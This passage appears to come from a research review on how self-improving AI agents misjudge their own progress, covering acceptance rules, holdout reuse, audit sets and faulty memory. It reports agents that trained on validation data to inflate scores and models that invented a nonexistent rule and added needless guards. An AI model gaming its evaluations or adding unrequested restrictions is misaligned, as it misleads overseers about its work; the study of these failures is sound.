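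Lock-in may help when most proposals are bad. In one small experiment on TREC with 64 items, drawing a new selection set every round instead of reusing one raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33 and the share that were harmful from 25% to 39%. The final gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. This exploratory comparison is not conclusive, because it had only three runs on each side and the fresh-set runs had fewer usable candidates per round. It suggests that fresh test items are not enough on their own if the agent still accepts any positive difference.

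### Agents that build machine-learning models

Hu and Tang's loops improved instructions, not scientific theories. Hu and Tang could mark every answer right or wrong by a fixed rule and check the result on 600 more questions. A theory rarely has that many test cases, and a research agent may judge a method on three experimental runs instead of 16 items. They also did not test agents or programming tasks. Their model predicts a stronger winner's curse where repeated runs of the same method give different results, if the spread of true gains stays the same.

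Agents that develop machine-learning models do work closer to research, and that work is still scored. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, built mainly at Meta and tested on 30 past data-science competitions. In one version, the agent chose how to split the data and reported its own validation scores. It beat 56.8% of human entrants on average after 24 hours of search, and 56.3% after 72 hours. In the standard version, a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden items, and the final solution was chosen using a further set. The agent then beat 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.

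Earlier researchers had blamed such stagnation on overfitting, in which the agent adapts its solutions to the particular validation items. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think lucky splits and faulty scores were the main cause. Choosing the final solution by its score on the set that had guided the search, rather than on the unseen set, made little difference. They also saw the most extreme form of lock-in, in which bugs in the agent's evaluation code produced perfect validation scores that no correctly scored solution could beat.

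With large validation sets, the winner's curse nearly disappears. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, with at least 5,000 validation examples each. Validation and held-out performance stayed close on all eight over up to several hundred attempts. This is consistent with the formula, by which 5,000 items would reduce the overstatement in the four-candidate example to about 0.03 points per round.

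The result depends on the agents not having direct access to the validation data. When Bertran and colleagues gave them access and told them to maximise validation performance whatever it took, 38 of 102 successive best models scored over 10% better on validation than on held-out data. Often the agents had trained on the validation examples. These gains vanished when a fresh agent repeated the work from a short description.

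### Limiting what the test reveals

The formula for the winner's curse describes one round on fresh test items. Reusing the same items adds another risk, because each new candidate can depend on earlier scores, so candidates can gradually fit the test. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues addressed this problem in 2015 with the reusable holdout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) summarises the idea as controlled release of information, in which an analyst may consult the same held-out data many times if each answer reveals little about the data.

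A theorem that Bertran and colleagues credit to Dwork's group makes this precise. Suppose the test data can influence the agent's final model only through a message, and that there are $M$ possible messages, each of which leads to one model. Let $n$ be the number of test items, and let each item's loss lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured and true losses of all $M$ models differ by at most

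$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on how many different messages the agent could have received, not on how clever the agent is. For any one model fixed in advance, a large gap between measured and true loss is very unlikely, and adding up these small probabilities over all $M$ models gives the bound.

*VERSE* (2026) calculates how much different kinds of feedback can reveal per round. With a test of 16 pass-or-fail tasks, telling the agent only whether it improved reveals at most 1 bit. The exact score can take 17 values, or about 4 bits. A list of which tasks got better, got worse or stayed the same can reveal about 25 bits, and full records of the agent's attempts far more. Designers face a trade-off because the feedback that reveals the most is also the most useful for fixing mistakes. They can avoid it by drawing that feedback from a separate set of tasks, as Hu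 and Tang did.

Bertran and colleagues tried the one-bit version, in which the agent learns only whether each model beat the best so far. It is a variant of the Ladder, a scheme that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed for competition leaderboards. If the agent may submit 50 models and improve at most seven times, about 14 million sequences of answers can precede the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the general bound on the error is then 4.7 points, and the actual gaps in the experiments were at most 1.9. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. With 16 examples, the same calculation gives a useless bound of 83 points, because restricting feedback cannot make up for a test that is too small.

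### Stricter acceptance rules

Another remedy is to demand more than a higher score. If the noise is independent between candidates, Hu and Tang show that the best rule for a single round is to accept the winner only if its measured gain exceeds

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a proposed change. In the earlier example, with $\mu = -2$ points, the threshold is 6.9 points for 16 items and 0.4 points for 256. Greedy acceptance sets it at zero, which is right only if the average proposal is neither good nor bad.

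An agent seldom knows $\mu$ or $s$, and PACE, the test that ZayxShawn proposes, doesn't require them. It works like a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1 and bets only on items where the candidate and the incumbent get different results. Each win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each loss halves it. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the agent accepts the change once the wealth reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. The agent can stop at any point without invalidating the test.

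ZayxShawn tested the rule on small models that edited their own instructions, using 40 items to select changes and 120 fresh items to check them. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful line. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42% brought no improvement, while PACE removed the harmful line and kept no other changes. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE kept fewer than one. Of the changes greedy acceptance kept, 72 to 100% were useless or harmful, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

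These results look much better than Hu and Tang's, probably mostly because of the size of the available gains. Removing the harmful line raised accuracy by 57 to 74 points, a gain large enough to see within a few items. The first rewrites on TREC typically improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points, which is too little to detect reliably with 16 items. A conventional significance test at the 5% level accepted two changes in eight runs of the smaller model and one in eight runs of the larger. Those runs finished 7.4 and 12.3 points behind greedy acceptance.

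Milder rules did not beat greedy acceptance either. One chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. This rule finished 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance on average. Another used a pilot study to estimate $\mu$ and $s$ and finished 2.1 points behind (p = 0.06). Yet on isolated decisions with fresh sets of 16 items, the pilot-based rule gained 0.28 points per decision while greedy acceptance lost 0.47. Lock-in could explain the contrast, because in a whole run the incumbent's inflated score already acts as a threshold. Hu and Tang tried PACE only on isolated decisions, where it gained 0.02 points with 16 items because it accepted almost nothing.

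PACE also limits the risk of each decision and not of the whole run, and its guarantee lapses if the agent first picks the best of several candidates on the same items. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* closes this gap with a rule called REUSE. The agent learns only whether it may keep a change, and the rule divides an error budget $\alpha$ among all the histories of decisions that could have led to the current round. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison may use

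$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and eight candidates, a change in the first round could pass by winning 10 items and losing none, if the whole allowance goes to the test. In round 20, after three accepted changes, it would need 40 wins without a loss. A selection set of 16 items is large enough for the first change but not the second. The published experiments used 2,000 or 10,000 items to improve a program that classifies land cover. REUSE made the record of improvements trustworthy by cutting the share of false ones from as much as 20.7% to zero, but its final programs were no better than the best alternatives, with performance within 0.04 points of theirs.

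*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a related budget that also accounts for how each accepted edit changes the conditions under which the agent is judged, but it does not prove that the combined system is safe. The *Evidence-Governed Adoption* proposal avoids reusing test data by requiring the agent to freeze each candidate before collecting a fresh sample to test it. This is statistically simpler but needs a constant supply of new data.

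All these rules use an average score, which can rise while performance on one category of task falls. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, had a language model edit instructions for several categories of reasoning task. In 13 of 30 runs without a check on each category, at least one fell below the permitted level at some point while the average rose. Comparing each category with the incumbent's score would still let losses accumulate, because if each change may lower a score by 2 points, ten changes may lower it by 20. Hamm and Zhang compare each category with its starting level or the best level it has reached, which limits the total loss to the tolerance plus measurement error. No category fell below the permitted level in their 30 runs with either rule. For a research agent, the category that gets worse might be a type of data that its older methods handled correctly.

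### Audit sets

A designer who can't prevent bad selections can still check the reported progress on an audit set, a held-out set used for nothing else. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds on 64 audit items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. In those loops, the self-reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points.

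That error is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so a single audit of this size cannot show whether a particular run improved. Doubling the audit to 128 items reduces the error only to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred items. Shrinking each recorded gain according to the reliability $h^2$, which the loop estimates from its own scores, requires less testing. This removed most of the average bias across all runs, but in individual settings the corrected gains ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. It also cannot correct the inflation that all candidates share on a reused test set.

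The audit set also has to stay separate from selection. If an agent abandons a line of work because of a poor audit score, audit scores will begin to overstate the quality of the work that remains. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) raises the same issue for published benchmark results, where the winning score may overstate how the whole tuning procedure would perform on new data if developers tune their instructions on the benchmark's items. An audit also doesn't correct for an evaluator's bias if the same evaluator scores the audit items.

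### A frozen copy as a control

Noise can create apparent gains even when nothing has changed. Running an untouched copy of the agent through the same tests is one way to count these false gains. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* for an 8-billion-parameter language model that trained on its own answers. Their method deals with changes to a model's weights, but the control would work equally well for an agent that rewrites its instructions or memory.

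The frozen model answered 200 mathematics problems twice. On the second run, it solved 6 problems it had previously got wrong and missed 9 it had previously solved, as if it had learned some and forgotten others. The researchers had set it to choose the most likely answer each time, which should have given identical results. Most of the changes came from the way the server processes several requests together. Processing requests one at a time reduced the share of problems that changed between right and wrong from 8% to 2%.

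The control also undermined a common test for new abilities, which counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. By that test, the frozen copy gained 7 of 25 previously unsolved problems without any training. It solved each of the seven only once, so requiring two successes reduced its rate to zero. But Xu and colleagues also compared many other evaluations of the untrained model with each other, and across 110 comparisons the rate under the stricter rule was 5.8%, higher than the 4.8% that one of the self-training methods had scored. A single run of the control is therefore a noisy measurement, and in this study the estimate became stable only with about nine evaluations of the untrained model.

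They then pooled 11 such evaluations and tested each problem separately, correcting for the number of tests. When they held out each evaluation of the frozen model in turn, this approach found no false gains. On 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, self-training improved at most 2 per run, while training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, one self-training method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model no longer solved 106 problems it had solved before, and noise alone would account for only about 8 of these. The study covers three rounds of training on one model, so it does not show that longer self-training must fail.

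A frozen copy can't reveal errors that arise only because the agent has changed. The model that learned from a stronger teacher also picked up its long-winded style, so the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The scoring program counted the unfinished answers as failures, which made the most effective training method look the most destructive. The frozen copy kept its old style, so it didn't reveal the problem. The researchers found it by recording how many answers the limit cut off at each stage.

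## Storing false lessons in memory

Many agents add lessons to memory without testing them. EvoScientist writes to its two memories after every project, without using a selection set to decide which entries stay. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents explore a world of blocks and rocks and keep notes on what they learn. After 30 hours, some of them performed worse than agents that had learned nothing. One had noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers compared two copies of this agent that were identical except that they had erased this belief from one. That copy built taller towers, so the false note probably caused the harm, though they tested only one false belief this way.

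Three processes can add errors to an agent's memory. In propagation, the agent retrieves a stored error and copies it. In reproduction, a false lesson shapes the agent's actions, and the agent later infers the same lesson from the record of those actions. In fabrication, the agent draws a lesson from a failure that never happened. These processes need different remedies, because deleting a false entry stops the agent from copying it but doesn't remove the records the entry has already shaped or stop the agent from inventing new failures.

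### Copying a stored error

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies error propagation in three agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent stores past tasks with its own answers. For a new task, it retrieves the one to four most similar records and uses them as examples.

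The researchers compared four rules for adding records to a small initial memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every answer | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add answers that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add answers that match the known solution | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

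On the driving task, the agent did worse with a language model vetting its records than with no new records. The model and the strict rule approved almost the same number of answers (981 and 998), so the model must have let in many of the wrong ones. The model's instructions allowed it to count a path as a success if the car moved forward, stayed in its lane and hit nothing, while the strict rule required the path to lie close to the correct one.

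The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answers. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar questions tend to have similar answers. A better test compared the driving agent with an error-free version, which retrieved the same examples but saw the correct path in each instead of the agent's own. The error-free version was better from the start. Its lead grew when the agent stored every answer or relied on the language model's approval, as one would expect if flawed examples lead the agent to produce more flawed paths. The lead shrank under the strict rule, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the correct ones.

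Deleting bad records helps only if the agent can recognise them. One method removed any record that the agent had used several times with poor results on average. When the results were scored against known solutions, this raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the language model scored them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, below the 60.3% that the agent achieved with its initial memory alone. An unreliable evaluator can thus lead an agent to delete good records as well as store bad ones. Research agents usually have to rely on such an evaluator, because nobody yet knows the answers to their questions.

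### Lessons that go beyond the evidence

An agent can record what happened accurately and still draw a false lesson from it. Often the lesson is too broad. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), free-text lessons often helped with similar tasks but did harm in cases just outside those where they applied, and vague lessons did more harm than specific ones. Some of the harmful lessons contained a valid rule, and narrowing its scope kept much of the benefit while reducing the harm. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an agent learned to stop troubleshooting after three failed explanations even when repairs were still available. Stronger models generally made fewer errors of this kind.

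Learning only from successes doesn't keep false lessons out of memory, because a correct answer can hide faulty reasoning, as *Hippo* (2026) points out. Frequent revision doesn't solve the problem either. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines systems in which a language model keeps rewriting past trajectories into general lessons. The memories first became more useful, then less so, and sometimes ended up worse than no memory. The same trajectories produced quite different lessons depending on when the model updated its memory, and an agent that kept the trajectories as they were did about as well as the ones that rewrote them. But in the experiments with *Hippo*, an agent that kept adding experience without revising its memory also did worse than an agent with no memory. Much seems to depend on whether the agent can still check a lesson against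 the original record.

### How a deleted lesson can return

Suppose the agent in the earlier data-cleaning example stores the false lesson that it should drop incomplete records from its test data. The lesson raises its scores, so the agent follows it in its next twenty projects. A designer then notices the mistake and deletes the lesson, but the twenty trajectories are still in memory. When the agent next looks for what its successful projects have in common, it finds that it dropped incomplete records in all of them, and it stores the lesson again.

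Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They define the descendants of a lesson as the later lessons that the agent inferred, directly or through several generations, from trajectories produced while the lesson was in use. Let $S$ be the stored lessons, $D$ the descendants of lesson $s_0$ that are among them, and $M$ the stored trajectories. If a designer deletes a set of lessons $R$, what remains is

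$$S^{+} = S \setminus R, \qquad D^{+} = D \setminus R, \qquad M^{+} = M.$$

If $R$ contains only $s_0$, then $D$ stays the same, because a lesson is not its own descendant. The designer can delete any of the lessons without changing the trajectories.

An error returns in this way if three things happen in turn. The agent draws on a trajectory shaped by a faulty lesson when it writes a new one (probability $q$), the new lesson is then faulty too (probability $\alpha$), and the agent stores it (probability $\eta$). The probability of all three is $q\alpha\eta$. For example, values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 give a probability of 18% for each new lesson. A designer could reduce this to zero by excluding every affected trajectory ($q = 0$) or rejecting every faulty lesson ($\eta = 0$). The formula covers a single new lesson and does not imply that errors must multiply over time.

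Trajectories also record outcomes, so they contain evidence against any lesson that clearly lowers an agent's scores. Errors that the evaluator rewards, like the one about incomplete records, are the most likely to return. An agent may also follow a lesson so consistently that it has no trajectories without that lesson for comparison.

The direct evidence that lessons pass on errors is only an association. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate on held-out tasks was at least 5 percentage points lower when it retrieved the lesson than when it did not. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. But an agent may retrieve a sound lesson mainly for hard tasks, where its success rate is low. Its success rate will also be low with any descendants of that lesson that deal with the same tasks,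 so the association would appear even if no error had passed from one lesson to the next. The researchers also lacked the number of lessons in each group, so it is hard to say how reliable the largest gap is.

### Discarding lessons after use

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, which keeps the trajectories and discards the lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves a few similar trajectories and either uses them directly or draws on them to write guidance that it deletes after the task. The guidance can include actions that worked, an overall strategy or warnings about past mistakes.

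To choose between these four options, the agent usually looks up the ten most similar tasks in its log and picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat r + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the option's average reward on those tasks, with more weight on similar and recent ones, and $n$ is the number of those tasks that used the option. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if the agent had to write guidance. The second term encourages the agent to try options with a short record, adding 0.54 for an option used twice and 0.38 for one used four times. The agent still learns from its scores, so an evaluator that overrated one kind of guidance would bias the choice.

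The experiments used three text-based benchmarks: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school-level science (ScienceWorld). Three language models each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. They repeated the procedure three times. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks that each agent completed after the tenth round, averaged over the three benchmarks.

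| What the agent stores | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 |
| Lessons only | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 |
| Trajectories and lessons | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 |
| Trajectories only | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and on average it needed the fewest model calls per task of the four memory designs. Both exceptions involved Gemma. On household chores, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes comments on its failures, scored 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. On the science tasks, storing both trajectories and lessons scored 56.3%, compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. Neither difference is large relative to the variation between repetitions.

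Adding lessons to stored trajectories lowered the score of Llama, the weakest model, by about 10 points and Qwen's by about 5, but raised Gemma's by about 2. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results fit the finding that stronger models draw fewer false lessons.

Another experiment compared agents that deleted their guidance after use with agents that stored it for later tasks. With Llama, deletion raised success from 26.7% to 54.7% on household chores and from 34.0% to 46.3% on shopping. With Qwen, the gains were 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points. This is good evidence against storing such guidance, but it doesn't show that the guidance was false. The agent wrote it for one task, so it may have suited others poorly. The experiment also can't separate reproduction from copying, because deletion stops the agent from copying old guidance but leaves the trajectories that the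 guidance influenced.

Deliberately false lessons did little direct harm in a small test. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write correct and incorrect versions of the same skills, then gave them to Qwen for 30 app-based tasks. Qwen completed about seven tasks without any skills, twelve with the correct ones and six with the incorrect ones, so the incorrect skills did harm mainly by taking the place of correct ones.

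Vetting lessons before storing them gave mixed results. On the shopping tasks, the success rate of an agent that stored only lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence reduced its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. These are single comparisons without error estimates, on a test set of only 100 tasks.

Anti-Persistence also makes the agent throw away its good lessons along with the bad ones. This matters little when a task takes at most 50 steps and ends in a clear success or failure. But the record of a research project can be far longer and harder to interpret, and an agent that had to work out its lessons again each time would have more chances to get them wrong.

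### Fixing failures that never happened

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would invent a failure in order to fix it. Each model saw the records of 12 short board games and was offered a choice of guards, small programs that check or repair an agent's moves. One guard blocked violations of a "special rule". The records labelled every move legal, so the right choice was to add no guards.

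When the moves followed no pattern, the models chose this guard in 0 of 60 runs. When some games happened to repeat a square, they chose it in 15 of 60. In one run, the model glm-5.1 explained that a repeated move "violates the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice", although the game had no such rule. When the researchers inserted a real violation, the models chose the guard in all 60 runs, so they could recognise a case where it was needed.

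Most of the false fixes came from one model. Glm-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15, out of its 12 runs, and two of the five models produced none. The overall rate of 25% therefore says little about language models in general. The experiment is more informative about when the invention happens, because in single decisions it needed three conditions at once:

- *A pattern that resembles a familiar rule.* When the researchers planted repeated squares, the models added the guard in 13 of 60 runs. Three other patterns, such as moves along one column, produced no false fixes in 180 runs.
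- *Doubt about whether the rules are complete.* One added sentence, which stated that the labels covered every rule of the game, reduced the rate to 0 of 60.
- *An instruction that assumes failures.* The original prompt described "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. When it mentioned "logged games" and asked for whatever guards they warranted, the rate was again 0 of 60.

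(With 60 runs, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.)

The researchers then ran a loop of four rounds in which models could add guards but never remove them. Whether the false guard accumulated depended on the acceptance rule. Under a rule that accepted any change that did not lower the score, the false guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. It had no effect on the games, so adding it did not lower the score. A stricter rule, which required the score to rise, blocked the false guard when a model proposed it alone, but in 2 of 60 runs it was accepted alongside guards that fixed real faults. A third rule required the model to name a game with a failure that the guard would remove, and a program checked the claim. Under this rule, no run acquired the false guard, and all 60 still acquired the useful ones.

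The instructions in the loop did not assume failures, and the models could see that the score was already perfect. Yet one model that had never invented a violation in single decisions did so in 5 of 12 runs of the loop. The researchers attribute this to the role, since a model whose job is to add guards tends to add some. In rounds that began without the false guard, it was added 5% of the time on average. If that rate held, most runs would have it after 20 rounds, but that may be too pessimistic, because only 3 of the 11 additions came in the last two rounds.

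Allowing models to remove guards would help, but models that trust a faulty record can also remove useful guards. In a separate experiment, models removed useless guards 88% of the time when asked to look again. But when the researchers gave them a record that wrongly listed a useful guard as worthless, the models removed that guard 96% of the time.

Guarding against the imaginary fault did no damage in this game, because the guard never blocked a legal move. In research, an agent that wrongly suspected contamination in its samples might add a filter that discarded good data, and an evaluator that checked only for remaining contamination would approve the filter. How often this would happen is unknown, and false fixes are easy to overcount. In a computer-security version of the experiment, models seemed to add needless defences in 59 of 60 runs, but some of the supposedly harmless inputs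 did contain attacks. After the researchers corrected this and other flaws, the rate was 20%, not reliably different from the 15% in a neutral control.

### Passing on an evaluator's bias

An evaluator that chooses which of an agent's answers to store can also introduce its own preferences into memory. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether the memory passes such a preference on to another agent. One agent wrote four answers to each open-ended question, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which ones to store. A second agent then answered new questions with access to either this memory or one built by an unbiased evaluator. Liu measured how much the scores differed between the two memories, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

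The bias passed through memory in only one of three models. With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the oldest of them, the difference was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). It was zero with DeepSeek V4-Pro and in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Summarising the memories first reduced the effect on V4-Chat to 2.03, probably because summaries shorten long answers. Rewriting a memory can therefore remove one kind of bias, though it may introduce other errors.

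Liu also tested an evaluator that favoured appeals to authority, such as "studies show". An exploratory run suggested that this bias spread strongly, but it did not spread at all in 15 controlled runs.

These negative results suggest that not every bias will spread, but they are weak evidence that newer models are immune, because a stronger bias might still have spread. The stored answers in the biased memory averaged 298 words, compared with 290 in the unbiased one, so the newer models had very little bias to pick up. In the authority tests with general questions, the candidate answers all received similar scores, so the evaluator had little basis for choosing among them.

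### Testing a correction before keeping it

Some systems try to keep false lessons out of memory. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a rule called "No Execution, No Memory". The agent discards guesses and failed attempts, and considers lessons for long-term storage only at milestones, such as when it completes part of a task or recovers from an error. This filters out pure speculation, but it also leaves the agent without a record of what failed. Reaching a milestone also doesn't prove that the agent understood why it got there.

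*EvoSim* (Song, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for storing lessons. The system builds physical models of batteries and compares their predictions with measurements. When a model fails, EvoSim records the failure and may propose a correction and predict its effect. It stores the correction as a procedure only after applying it and finding that the results support the predicted effect. It also records the conditions in which the correction worked. EvoSim decides separately whether to accept the battery model, so it can reject a model and still keep a method learned while building it.

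One procedure began with a voltage model that differed from a reference program by 88.5 millivolts. EvoSim traced the error to the model updating its variables continuously instead of once per second, and recorded this as a cause to test. The corrected model differed from the reference by only 4.1 millivolts, and EvoSim stored the correction as a procedure. It then applied the procedure to 24 combinations of temperature and driving pattern, where the average difference was 4.5 millivolts. The stored procedure cites this evidence but is still limited to one type of model and to data recorded once per second. When a later attempt failed because it converted the temperature to kelvin twice, EvoSim added the failure to the procedure as a reason to check the conversion.

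Song and colleagues tested the value of such procedures by starting three runs from the same faulty model. One run had no earlier record, one had a chronological summary of the previous investigation, and one had the checked procedure. Their best valid models missed the measured voltage by 89.5, 89.4 and 22.0 millivolts respectively. The run with the procedure needed two attempts, while the others made no real progress in twelve. The difference is large, but there was only one run of each kind. The procedure also spelled out the formula, while the summary mentioned only the general cause, so the advantage may have come from the extra detail rather than the checking.

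A larger comparison covered 45 pairs of runs on 11 modelling tasks, with stored procedures available to only one run in each pair. The physical model had a serious fault in 33 of the runs without stored procedures and 21 of the runs with them (p = 0.0075, or 0.015 after correction for testing six types of failure). This is some of the best evidence that stored lessons can help with real scientific work. However, it does not show how much the rule contributed, because the comparison runs had no stored procedures at all. A direct test would compare checked corrections with equally detailed unchecked ones.

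The rule also depends on how the agent decides that a correction has worked. EvoSim can compare its predictions with measured voltages, but an agent that relies on a language model's opinion would store any correction that the model wrongly approved. A correction that works in one setting may also do harm in another, so *When Should Agents Remember?* proposes testing each lesson on cases near the edge of its range and on older tasks before storing it. The original failure must also be real, because a guard against an imaginary violation would seem to work perfectly when no violations occurred after the agent added it. EvoSim is partly protected against this when it starts from a measured error, because it can compare that error before and after the correction.

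## Giving up on good directions too early

An agent can also wrongly conclude that a good idea doesn't work, and it is less likely to discover this mistake than the opposite one. It keeps using a method it overrates, so new results can expose the error, but it stops using a method it underrates and collects no more evidence about it. EvoScientist's "Do-not-repeat notes" can lead the agent to abandon a sound idea because it failed to write working code for it.

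### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They show that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options, so these learners seem to dislike risk even if they don't.

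The effect can appear even if a learner never gives up on an option entirely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner that samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the option's true average is zero and its standard deviation is 1, the learner's final estimate will average −0.14 and be negative 59% of the time. This is because ten new samples shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one new sample shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. A research agent does much the same if it follows a promising pilot with a full study and a disappointing one with a quick second look.

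The bias fades as learners collect more samples. Learners who start from a correct prior and update by Bayes' rule also avoid it on average, but most of them still end up underestimating a typical option, and a minority who overestimate it balance the average.

### What a second chance costs

Suppose a good research direction succeeds in 60% of attempts and a worthless one appears to succeed in 20%. An agent that drops a direction after one failure loses 40% of the good ones at the first attempt. It could instead wait for two or three failures in a row, but it would then spend more time on the worthless ones.

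| Failures in a row before dropping | Good directions lost at the first opportunity | Good directions left after three attempts | Worthless directions left after three attempts | Average attempts spent on a worthless direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 21.6% | 0.8% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 16% | 74.4% | 23.2% | 2.81 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 93.6% | 48.8% | 4.77 |

The last column uses the formula for the average number of attempts before $r$ failures in a row, when each attempt fails with probability $q$:

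$$\frac{1-q^r}{(1-q)\,q^r}.$$

Waiting for three failures therefore wastes about 3.5 extra attempts on each worthless direction, but 72 more of every 100 good directions survive their first three attempts. If half of all directions are good, saving one good direction wastes about 5 attempts. This rises to about 44 if one in ten is good, and about 480 if one in a hundred is good. Those extra attempts may be acceptable if each takes five minutes on a computer, and impractical if each takes a month in a laboratory.

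In this example, good directions fail 40% of the time and worthless ones 80%, so a single failure is weak evidence that only halves the odds that a direction is good. If one direction in ten is good, the probability falls from 10% to 5.3% after one failure and to 1.4% after three. The 1.4% figure assumes that the attempts fail independently. If a bug in shared code caused the first failure, it will probably cause the next two as well, and three failures will be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

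### Why an optimal learner can settle for less

Even an agent that weighs every attempt perfectly can give up on a good direction too early. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 with a model of a seller who doesn't know how customers will respond to different prices. He treated the problem as a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose payout rates the player must learn by pulling them. As *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) explains, Rothschild found that a seller who follows the best possible policy is not, in general, certain to learn the truth eventually. The result depends on discounting, which means that the seller values later profits less than immediate ones.

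Suppose an agent has an established method that works 50% of the time and a new direction that is equally likely to be good (60%) or worthless (20%). Each success is worth 10% less than it would have been one attempt earlier. Let $b$ be the agent's confidence that the new direction is good. Even if one more attempt would reveal the whole truth, it would be worth making only if

$$0.5-(0.2+0.4b)\;\le\; 9\times 0.1\,b.$$

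The left side is the expected loss from trying the new direction once. The right side is the expected later benefit, since a good direction adds 0.1 successes per attempt and all future attempts together are worth nine immediate ones. The condition holds only if $b$ is at least 23%. After two failures the agent's confidence is 20%, so it should stop trying the new direction. The established method provides no information about that direction, so the agent will never have a reason to return to it.

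A good direction fails its first two attempts 16% of the time, so the agent abandons at least 16% of good directions. It may stop even sooner, because a real attempt gives only partial information. If successes lose only 1% of their value per attempt, the agent stops after at most six failures and abandons at least 0.4% of good directions. Patience never removes the risk completely. According to *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023), whenever rewards are discounted and the options are independent, an optimal learner may settle on the worse option.

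Stopping is the right choice for this agent but may be wrong for its successors. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) examines a series of learners that each have a fixed number of rounds and pass on their data. Each learner can explore, but it chooses what is best for its own rounds. In every version of the problem, not just unusually hard ones, the series can fail to learn which option is best, however many rounds each learner has. A research agent that inherits the records of earlier projects is in a similar position if each project values only its own results.

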